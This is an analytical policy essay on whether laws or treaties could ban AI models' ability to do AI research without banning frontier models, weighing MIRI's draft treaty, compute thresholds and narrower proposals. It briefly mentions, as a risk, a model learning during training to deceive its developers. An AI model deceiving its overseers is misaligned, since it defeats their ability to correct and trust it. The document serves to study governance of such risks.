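# Can AI research ability be banned without banning frontier AI models?

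## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI research ability is the ability to do the work that produces better AI models: writing and speeding up the code that trains them, running experiments and interpreting the results, and choosing what to try next. In 2025 and 2026, legislators, campaigners and researchers proposed laws and treaties to keep AI models from having this ability, or to keep people from using it. One argument holds that such a law or treaty cannot forbid the models that do AI research without also forbidding the ordinary useful ones that write business software, answer questions and summarise documents. According to this argument, the skills are largely the same, so a ban on research-capable models would in effect ban frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

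### Why anyone wants such a ban

The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held on the subject, names two dangers that would arise well before any explosion: researchers would understand and oversee less of their own work, and everybody else would have less time to react to its results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds a concern for treaty inspectors. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so a model that can do AI research could go on improving AI methods on hardware that is much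 easier to hide.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in a loose and a strict sense, and the difference affects what a ban would cover. Loosely, it means any help that AI gives in building its successors. This is already happening. Several companies report that models write most of their new code. Strictly, it means AI that improves itself without people. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who wants a US–China treaty against AI "that can train itself", also says nobody can build such AI yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

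### Banning an ability and restricting a use

A capability ban forbids building or holding a model that can do a particular thing, regardless of how anyone uses it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) sketches one aimed at AI research. Under it, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research. Some versions also cover models that someone could modify to gain the ability. Barnett's category of dangerous systems includes such models, as does Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which targets systems of human-level ability and above.

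A use restriction forbids a given activity but leaves the model itself lawful. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a small one in November 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. The rule allows every other use, and applying it doesn't require measuring how good the model is at AI research.

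### What AI research consists of

AI companies divide AI research between research engineers and research scientists, and Toner and colleagues sort the tasks the same way. For assessing a ban, it is more useful to divide the work into four parts and compare each with similar work that programmers do outside AI.

Engineering covers writing the code for an experiment, finding bugs, building datasets and making programs run faster. A programmer at an online shop does similar work when she adds a payment method, traces a crash or speeds up a slow search page. Running an experiment means changing how a model trains, launching the run, checking that it doesn't crash and collecting the numbers. The shop also runs an experiment when it shows half its visitors a new checkout page and the other half the old one.

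Interpreting results means working out why a change helped, or whether the difference is just noise. An analyst at the shop does this when she discovers that the new page sold more only because a bug had sent every phone user to the old one. Choosing directions means deciding which ideas get the available people and chips before anybody knows which will work. A product manager does something loosely similar when she picks next quarter's features from a list of forty requests, but she can ask her customers. Someone who commits months of computing to an untried training method has to rely mostly on judgement, which IFP, a Washington think tank, calls "research taste".

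Speeding up code is one job that shows how close the overlap can be. Suppose one engineer has to speed up the code that trains a language model, and another a video encoder, the program that compresses raw video into a file small enough to stream.

| Step | Training code | Video encoder | Does the step differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a baseline | Time the program on a fixed model and fixed chips | Time the program on a fixed set of clips | No |
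| Find where the time goes | Run a profiler; find chips idling while they wait for data from one another | Run a profiler; find most of the time going into the search for matching blocks between frames | No |
| Rewrite the slow part | Merge operations so that data travels to memory less often; send data while computing | Handle many pixels per instruction; spread the work over more processor cores | Only in background knowledge |
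| Check that the output is still good | Train for hours or days and compare the model's error with that of the old code | Encode the clips and compare picture quality and file size | Yes: the check is slower, dearer and noisier for training |
| Decide whether to keep the change | Judge whether a gain in a small run will hold in a very large one | Judge whether the speed is worth a slightly larger file | Yes |
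| Put it into use | Review the code, merge it, watch for failures | Review the code, merge it, watch for failures | No |

The steps that differ do so mainly because training runs are long and large. Scher reports a complaint from practitioners that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, a problem encoder programmers seldom have. Otherwise the two jobs differ only in their consequences. A faster encoder saves a streaming firm money, while faster training code lets an AI company train a stronger model on the same budget.

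There is some evidence that the overlap exists in models as well as in people. IFP cites a long-running test in which Anthropic's models have to speed up AI training code. The models now clearly beat humans given the same time, and IFP takes this as a sign that general gains in coding carry over to AI research. However, Anthropic ran the test on its own models, and speed is unusually easy to score. The task also favours the argument because it comes from engineering, where the everyday counterpart is nearly exact. The encoder column would have been much harder to fill in for a choice between two untried training methods.

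### The argument in six steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI research ability and general coding and reasoning ability rise together from model to model.
2. No developer can remove the research ability from a model without spoiling the general ability.
3. The ban depends on what a model can do, whatever anyone does with it.
4. Hence the ban covers frontier models.
5. Hence states will find the ban harder to ratify, because they would be giving up the most useful models there are.
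6. Hence inspectors will find it harder to enforce, because far more people will have a reason to evade it.

Step 4 does not quite follow from the three premises, because it also needs an assumption about where the law sets its threshold. Amazon sets its own warning threshold at the point where a system can "replace human researchers and fully automate" frontier development, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). A treaty with a threshold that high would probably have allowed every model disclosed by October 2026. Once frontier models reached the threshold, if (1) and (2) are true, no company could build a better general model without crossing it. A low threshold would ban today's frontier models. It is much easier to ask a government for the high threshold, at least at first.

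How the ban is worded matters to premise (2) too. If it also covers models that somebody could modify to regain the ability, a developer who removes the ability has to make the removal survive later retraining by other people. This is much harder than making a model that does badly when tested.

Steps 5 and 6 are predictions about politics and enforcement, and either could be wrong even if step 4 is right. A government that fears frontier models more than it values them may prefer a broad ban to a narrow one. A broad ban may also be easier to enforce, if inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can assess models' abilities.

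There are three responses to the argument. One accepts all six steps and concludes that states should not adopt the ban. Its supporters usually want a use restriction instead, a rule for which (3) is false. IFP's proposal is of this kind. Government would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, and would encourage companies that pass the threshold to shift people and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

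Supporters of another response accept steps 1 to 4 and see no objection in them, because they want to halt frontier development anyway. Barnett's plan prohibits all training above a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of computing operations used to train a model. This stops every ability at once, so none has to be separated from the others. He partly concedes that ratification would be difficult. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today but might if they came to see a race to catastrophe as the alternative. He denies step 6, arguing that the hard part of enforcement is controlling how people run a dangerous model once it exists, and that a halt to training avoids that problem.

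The remaining response is that states can restrict research ability on its own. Its supporters have to deny (1) or (2), or set the line high enough that step 4 fails for now, as Khanna in effect does. Denying (2) means relying on methods such as filtering the training data or "unlearning", which means training a model to lose a chosen skill. Scher lists both as ways to produce models that a treaty could approve, but adds that they currently have serious robustness problems.

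### Three meanings of entanglement

Entanglement is the claim that AI research ability cannot in practice be had, withheld or measured separately from general coding and reasoning ability. The word can refer to three different claims. Statistical entanglement means that models with higher scores on general tests also tend to score higher on tests of AI research, which is premise (1). Causal entanglement means that the same training produces both abilities. Legal entanglement means that no workable definition separates the models a law should forbid from those it should allow.

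*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the causal claim to abilities that could give one state a decisive advantage over the others. It argues that these may emerge as a by-product of general capability, so guaranteeing their absence would require actively removing them. The blogger Zvi similarly argues in *AI #173* that nobody can remove a model's ability to hack without broadly removing its ability to code.

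None of the three kinds of entanglement implies another. For example, scores can move together without a common source. AI companies with growing budgets could pay for general training and, separately, for training on AI research tasks. Both scores would rise, but a company could drop the research training without weakening its models' other abilities. This is plausible, since Toner and colleagues observe that companies do tailor their models to AI research, the work their own staff know best.

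Two abilities can come from the same training even if their test scores are not correlated. If one course of training produces both abilities, but half the companies suppress the research ability before anyone tests the models, the correlation weakens or disappears even though the training has the same effects. Premise (2) therefore includes both causal entanglement and the further claim that developers cannot separate the two abilities after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that unlearning in general can make models safer but can also prevent some good uses of whatever the model has lost.

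A law can single out one of two things even if they go together or have the same cause. Height and weight go together, and the same growth produces both, yet boxing authorities sort fighters by weight alone because they can measure it. It is less clear whether AI research ability can be measured. Scher notes that evaluators cannot currently put an upper bound on what a model can do, so a low score does not prove that the ability is absent. A law can also restrict activities rather than abilities. Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts research that would bring general-purpose AI materially closer to superintelligence and exempts work on applications such as medical diagnosis, although both use much the same skills.

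Legal entanglement can also arise when the abilities are separate. Suppose that only a few models could recognize promising research directions, and that other models coded just as well without this ability. A treaty would still need a test for it, and in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark that measured it. The drafters would have to restrict something they could measure, most likely coding, and the treaty would then also cover the models that lack the research ability. Scher's 5% limit on code in the training data runs this risk.

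The argument that a ban would have to be broad depends on the claim that strong general ability always brings AI research ability with it. A model that matched the frontier in ordinary coding and reasoning but was poor at AI research would be evidence against this claim. The argument does not require the converse, that research ability always brings general ability. The experts at the workshop disagreed over whether a system able to automate AI research would be good at much else, and some expected it to need costly extra data for every new field. If they are right, somebody could build a narrow research model with little general ability.

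## The case that a ban on research-capable models is too broad to adopt

Some critics of AI bans accept that research ability comes with general ability and conclude that a capability ban is the wrong policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has come closest to saying this outright. In late 2025, he debated Max Tegmark on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Superintelligence*. Tegmark is a physicist whose Future of Life Institute had organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Ball argued that any prohibition would need a statutory definition, which would cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, fits a century of science into five or ten years and codes better than any person. It also speeds up AI research, because computer science is one of the fields in which it can run experiments. He guessed that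 such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. In practice, he said, legislators would just ban whatever model came two generations after the current one.

Ball was arguing against a ban on superintelligence, and AI research was one item in a list. A few months later, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, gave a reason the abilities overlap. It describes much of AI research as "essentially reducible to the engineering of software". However, he used this to argue that companies would soon automate the work, and drew no conclusion about bans. Other critics only imply that the abilities overlap. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument that this overlap would make a ban hard to ratify and enforce.

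### What a ban would forfeit

The simplest objection is that a ban would give up benefits in medicine, software and science along with the danger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raised this objection in a statement on the Sanders–Casar bill (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He added that China would carry on regardless. Castro was objecting to a ban on future advances in general and didn't mention AI research ability, so the losses he listed would count against a narrower ban only if it also stopped the models that bring the benefits.

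Some of the benefits would probably survive a ban. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised system that can't do AI research. Tegmark wants to keep such tools, and Fist and Khan, who co-wrote IFP's report, name AlphaFold as the sort of application companies could build while they slow down automated AI research. A ban with a high threshold would also leave existing general models in use. The main loss would be a general AI scientist like the one Ball imagined. ITIF gives no estimate of how much medical progress depends on having one.

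Supporters of a ban can accept all of this and still want one, because its breadth is no objection if the danger is as large as they think. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends an even broader measure, a ban on research into more efficient AI algorithms. It argues that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures needed to stop them would become onerous and fail sooner. The supplement calls this "very bad news, and not what we wish were true".

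The weight given to the lost benefits therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. During the debate Ball put the chance at 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed Tegmark's call, said no argument could get him below 1%. If the two men agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be and expected a ban to prevent it, Labenz should accept at least a hundred times the losses that Ball would. Better estimates of the medical benefits would do little to close a gap that large.

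Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and certainly needs an AI agency. But he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. For Marcus, how long a restriction lasts and whether other countries join it matter as much as how many models it covers.

### A banned class that grows

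A law with a fixed threshold would cover more ordinary models as they improved, including business software that nobody had in mind when the law was written. The libertarian magazine Reason says something like this has already happened with the Sanders–Casar bill. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the sponsors' own account implies that AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

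A California bill from 2024, SB 1047, shows how quickly a legal threshold can go out of date. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Critics pointed out that as computing got cheaper, the threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models, and legislators added a condition that the training must also cost at least $100 million. The threshold could also miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released both models in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

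Automated research would make a compute threshold even harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a model covered by the law to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design using too little compute to reach the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered model helped invent it, and whether the answer changes if people did half the inventing.

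This evidence is about using computing as a stand-in for ability. A law that referred to ability directly could have covered o1-mini, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a law gives companies a reason not to look for that ability. They also note that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. The incentive seems a serious problem for research ability, because much of the public evidence comes from tests that AI companies run on their own models. A company that could lose its main product by publishing a high score has good reason to stop running the test, or to run it badly.

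The growth of the banned class is a weaker objection by itself. A level of research ability that is dangerous when one company has it is hardly less dangerous when fifty do, so a supporter of the ban would want the law to cover all fifty. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest developers won't be enough, and that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be needed, although they warn that such limits would put personal liberty at risk. Growth counts against a ban mainly if the level was badly chosen, or if better defences have since made that level of ability safe.

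### Safety research uses the same ability

A model that can do AI research can also work on AI safety, so a ban would remove a tool that the ban's supporters have reason to want. IFP cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. IFP's plan to shift resources into safety relies on this kind of work.

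The comparison involved only two researchers and one problem, and Anthropic was again testing its own models. The result could also be expressed as a percentage. Much safety research can't be scored this way, such as deciding whether a well-behaved model would stay well behaved in a situation nobody has tried. IFP itself warns that progress on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* argues that automation is likely to speed up capability research, including work on dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks. If so, a company that keeps a research-capable model for safety work could also use it to build a more dangerous model, and may find that easier than the safety work.

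A ban that worked would reduce the need for safety research, because nobody would be building stronger models, but it wouldn't remove that need. Tegmark's call would lift the prohibition on superintelligence once there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, along with strong public support. Somebody has to do the research that would produce that consensus. Ball said in the debate that this research can't be done on paper, and that someone has to build at least large parts of the system and study it in a constrained setting.

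A ban could exempt approved safety laboratories, but this would replace the objection that the ban is too broad with one about who holds power. Ball worries that the approved group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as a global cartel of governments. Supporters could answer that a few supervised laboratories are easier to watch than a race between companies, but they would still have to say who runs the laboratories and who can overrule them.

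Tegmark denied that a law needs to define superintelligence. He compared AI to medicines, whose makers must show independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and that nobody can prove a negative. He said aviation regulators check whether turbine blades meet a chemical standard, and never ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane won't crash. Tegmark's approach removes the need to define superintelligence, but a regulator would still have to decide which models require a licence. Research ability is also an awkward case for this approach, because the harm may come from a later model that the licensed one helps to build, and drug trials don't measure anything comparable.

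### What a rule about models leaves out

The remaining argument is that the danger depends on what a developer does, and a rule about models doesn't cover most of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples. A company might guard an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would be alarming alone. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it.

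The last example applies easily to AI research. Suppose a company has one model that writes excellent training code and another that is good at judging which experiments to run. Each scores below the legal limit on a test of AI research, but together they might do research that neither could do alone. A ban would then have to cover combinations of models and the software that connects them, and almost any model could be part of one.

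A rule about models also treats everyone who has the same model alike. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), complained that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others who try. Howard doesn't want to slow AI self-improvement, but he argued that a company that does should make sure its own staff can't use the model for frontier research. Such a rule would restrict one organisation's research while leaving an accountant free to use the same model for spreadsheets.

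Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly disagree with the idea that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of models. They point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or health care. By their reading, a small firm might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media. A use restriction limited to AI research would apply to far fewer people, but it would still come too late for some of the risks Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, such as a model that learns during training to deceive its developers.

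### What the critics propose instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They leave open whether the duties would be light, such as regularly reporting new capabilities, or as heavy as the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. They expect some companies to try to avoid the law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but note that courts and banking regulators have long had ways to treat such subsidiaries as one firm.

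Drafters who take this approach still have to define which activities it covers. The sample wording covers work on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with reasoning comparable to typical human cognition, which describes nearly everything a frontier company does. Such broad wording does little harm if covered companies only have to report to the government, but it would do much more if the law also forbade them to automate AI research. Drafters would then have to separate AI research from ordinary software engineering, though only within a few companies, and they could leave everybody else's models alone.

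The first version of IFP's report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. It defines automated AI R&D as any use of AI to accelerate AI research and development, which would include an engineer asking a model to fix a script that loads training data. IFP's risk thresholds are meant to narrow this, but IFP leaves open whether to set them by the speed of the research or by the kind of ability the research is meant to produce.

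For now, IFP recommends 23 measures that it thinks would be worth having even if the danger proves small. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, protect whistleblowers, and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. Government and industry would build a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. The measures are partly meant to avoid a panicked response later. IFP warns that a public backlash could produce "poorly-reasoned policy measures", such as a broad ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also block computing for everything else. IFP's warning isn't about research-capable models, but the objection to banning them is similar, that the ban would also block other uses.

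Ball also favours disclosure, but doubts it is enough unless someone checks it. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he notes that new laws in California and New York already make large developers document catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which is where automated research happens. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a campaign group accused the company of breaking the California law, and no trusted body existed to settle the matter. Ball proposes that private organisations, overseen by the federal government, verify companies' claims much as auditors verify accounts. He opposes binding safety standards for now because he doubts officials could write good ones.

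All of these proposals assume there is time to learn more before acting. Barnett agrees that limits on research should ideally be narrow, so that people keep the benefits of AI that isn't catastrophically dangerous. But he thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that limits on human researchers will work far less well once models can do the research themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have predicted full automation by 2028, according to IFP. If governments haven't set thresholds and built ways to check them by then, the broad measures these critics oppose may be the only ones available.

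## The case for a broad halt to frontier development

Some people accept that research ability comes with general ability and conclude that governments should stop both from advancing. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) says that more powerful AI "directly correlates with being more dangerous". If he is right, a ban on every new frontier model isn't too broad, because any of them could be too dangerous.

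### From superintelligence to frontier models

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the public case for a halt in a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion. He argues that people have always controlled the most dangerous weapons, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives. Engineers grow such systems from data and can't explain how they work. Research on controlling them is falling behind, and even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. Miotti therefore calls an international prohibition "the only solution". He thinks governments could enforce one now, because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the data centres use as much power as small cities. Within a few years, he warns, building superintelligence may take too few resources for anyone to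 monitor.

Miotti takes hope from the fact that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them despite the non-proliferation treaty, and people who fear superintelligence think the world could not survive a single failure of that kind. According to MIRI (2026), if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

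The essay asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, which nobody has built. A reader could agree with all of it and still want next year's frontier model to be built. Scher uses an analogy to explain why frontier development should stop too. He says AI companies are driving towards a cliff in fog. They know they are getting closer but can't see how far away it is, so they should brake now. The case for halting frontier development depends on this uncertainty. If researchers could measure how close models are to dangerous ability, a ban could start much later and cover much less.

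### What the agreement would stop

In November 2025 Scher and three MIRI colleagues, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories, and each could veto its decisions. The central rule limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model.

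The table shows the limits and how long each run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep any larger group of AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 | Reported in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
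| New model, above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A developer who wants approval must hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

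Limits on computing would not be enough, because AI also improves through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

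Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or far cheaper to train, and methods that would let people train dangerous models outside monitored facilities. It also covers work on better AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would sort this research into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. The authors say they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research" but see no other way to make the computing limits last.

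### Why the limits are on computing

The proposal limits computing as a second choice to limiting what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but a developer can estimate in advance how many operations the training will take.

Testing a model after training would be too late. If the model could already do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it, which Barnett wants to avoid, and the model might discover algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware.

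Limiting the computing used to train models avoids most of the entanglement problem. An inspector needs to know how many operations a training run used, not whether the model is good at AI research or whether its developer has really removed that ability. The rule is no harder to apply even if AI research ability is as closely linked to other abilities as critics say.

The draft takes a similar approach to Ball's complaint about defining superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would apply the numerical limits and could mostly ignore the definition.

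The limit applies regardless of what a model is for, so without an exemption, a translation model trained with 10^25 operations would be illegal even if it were useless for AI research. The limit can also miss a small model that is unusually good at research, as o1-mini was at coding. The proposal reduces this risk by setting the limit low, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047, and by letting the technical body test lawful models after training. Officials could also check the training data, for example, to see whether somebody was training a model to automate AI research.

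These tests would mainly help officials decide whether to change the limits. A misleadingly low score would therefore do less harm than under a capability ban, where the score decides whether the model is legal. The limits would prevent developers from building most models large enough to worry the authors.

### Models already above the limit

The 10^24 limit is below the training compute of models that people already use. The authors estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low to allow for improvements in algorithms. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the major navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

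The draft wouldn't require anyone to scrap a model, however. People have already downloaded many of the models above the limit, so the authors consider a recall infeasible. Instead, the draft would cap further training at about a thirtieth of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. An accountant could keep her current AI assistant but couldn't expect a much better one. This would disrupt current users less than a capability ban with a low threshold.

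The agreement is only safe if existing models can't do much AI research, and the evidence for that is old. The paper says that as of August 2025 existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to speed the creation of superintelligence substantially. Scher made the same assumption in his talk that month, and said governments would have to draw the line elsewhere once someone had trained a dangerous model. Since then, companies have reported that models write most of their new code, and Anthropic's models have overtaken people at speeding up training code. The abstract in the July 2026 proceedings still says the agreement would probably suffice "if implemented today". That may be true, but supporting it would require newer evidence about what existing models can do.

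Existing models could also get better at research without further training. The authors acknowledge that someone might find a way to prompt an old model that greatly improves its performance. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting because it doesn't change the model itself.

If existing models are already good enough to matter, signatories would have to withdraw them or stop people from using them for restricted research. Withdrawal would break the draft's promise to preserve current uses, and might not work for models that people have downloaded. Policing their use would bring back the entanglement problem, because somebody would have to examine what people ask the models to do and separate AI research from ordinary programming, when much of the work looks the same, as the video encoder example showed.

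### Whether the exemptions can hold

The draft protects narrow systems in two ways. Article VIII permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". Article IV, which sets the training limits, lets the technical body make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations. These exceptions can include training runs above 10^24 operations.

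These exemptions should work reasonably well for programs that read X-rays or steer cars. Developers can improve such programs with more scans or more hours of driving, and nobody expects the improved versions to be able to design a language model.

They work less well for products that are useful because of their general skill. Suppose a drug company wants an assistant that reads papers, writes code to analyse the results and suggests the next experiment. A training method that made the assistant much better at these tasks would probably also make it better at AI research. Drug discovery is on the list of permitted research, but the training method would probably be restricted. The company could adapt an existing model using approved techniques and fewer than 10^23 operations. If this wasn't enough, it would need permission to build something close to a new frontier model.

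Every AI company has customers in medicine and could describe its next general model as a medical tool. If the technical body accepted such descriptions, frontier development would continue as medical work. If it refused, the world would lose the general AI scientist that Ball imagined, along with any medicines it might have found. The authors accept that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", and refusing would be more consistent with their argument.

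The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a more broadly worded version of the treaty. Article VIII of that version restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, with no exemption for particular applications. Taken literally, it would restrict research on training methods that make a customer-service chatbot cheaper to run, although officials might put such work in the controlled category and let it continue.

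Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty allows exceptions to the training limits only by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's governing council. The treaty's wording is broader than that of MIRI's later draft, so officials don't have to decide whether a piece of research advances general ability or only one application. The later draft protects more research, but someone has to make that decision each time.

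### What the authors leave unsettled

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest that governments start with smaller steps such as sharing information about large training runs. They describe many of their figures as best guesses, and say their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

Article VIII is the least finished part of the draft. It leaves the technical body to decide which research belongs in each category and to change the boundaries as the field develops. A member of the team said in an online discussion that they didn't yet have good answers about the details. The team expects the restrictions to do negligible damage outside AI, but concedes that they may have to be somewhat broad within it. Scher has also called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's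 weak points, and returned to the problem in the June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions.

This weakness affects the computing limits too. If research continued in secret and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after five years a lawful training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that now takes more than 200 times as much computing. The technical body could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers, which the authors call morally undesirable even if it were feasible. They also concede that a different approach to AI that needs much less computing could defeat the plan altogether.

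The authors expect a halt to last a long time, possibly decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Some companies hope AI could do this research quickly, in which case a short pause might be enough. The authors reply that early models may not be good enough to solve the hard problems, and that building more capable ones to help would create the danger the research is meant to prevent. This is a serious reply, but current models might still speed up safety research, and the draft would let people keep using them for it.

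Delaying a halt would weaken the plan. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier research agenda, favoured building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, and halting later. Governments might accept that more easily than an immediate halt. But the draft agreement relies on relatively few people being able to do frontier research, about 5,000 at the top companies by its authors' estimate. Inspectors can interview these people and track where they work, but this would reveal much less once models did most of the research.

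## The case that research ability can be restricted on its own

A halt to frontier development would stop models from doing AI research, but it would also stop better medical assistants and coding tools. Many people who fear recursive self-improvement think a narrower government restriction would be enough. Some would ban only AI that builds its successors without people. Others would keep the research skill out of otherwise useful models. Anthropic's chief executive would keep the models legal but limit when companies may use them to build new ones. Supporters of these proposals reject different steps of the six-step argument, so different evidence counts for and against each proposal.

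### A ban on AI that builds its successors alone

Khanna, the California congressman, made his proposal on NBC's Meet the Press on 27 September 2026, shortly after the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI risks. IANS reported that he wants a treaty that both countries can verify, some monitoring of frontier laboratories, and a working group of American and Chinese technologists to agree on common safeguards. He expects Beijing to be interested because it doesn't want to lose control of AI either. He thinks self-improving AI is a bigger risk to a closed society than to an open one.

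Khanna said such a ban "should not be controversial", and it would disrupt little at first. If he is right that nobody can build such AI yet, the ban would take no product off the market. Even AI companies could keep using models to write training code, as long as people still directed the training.

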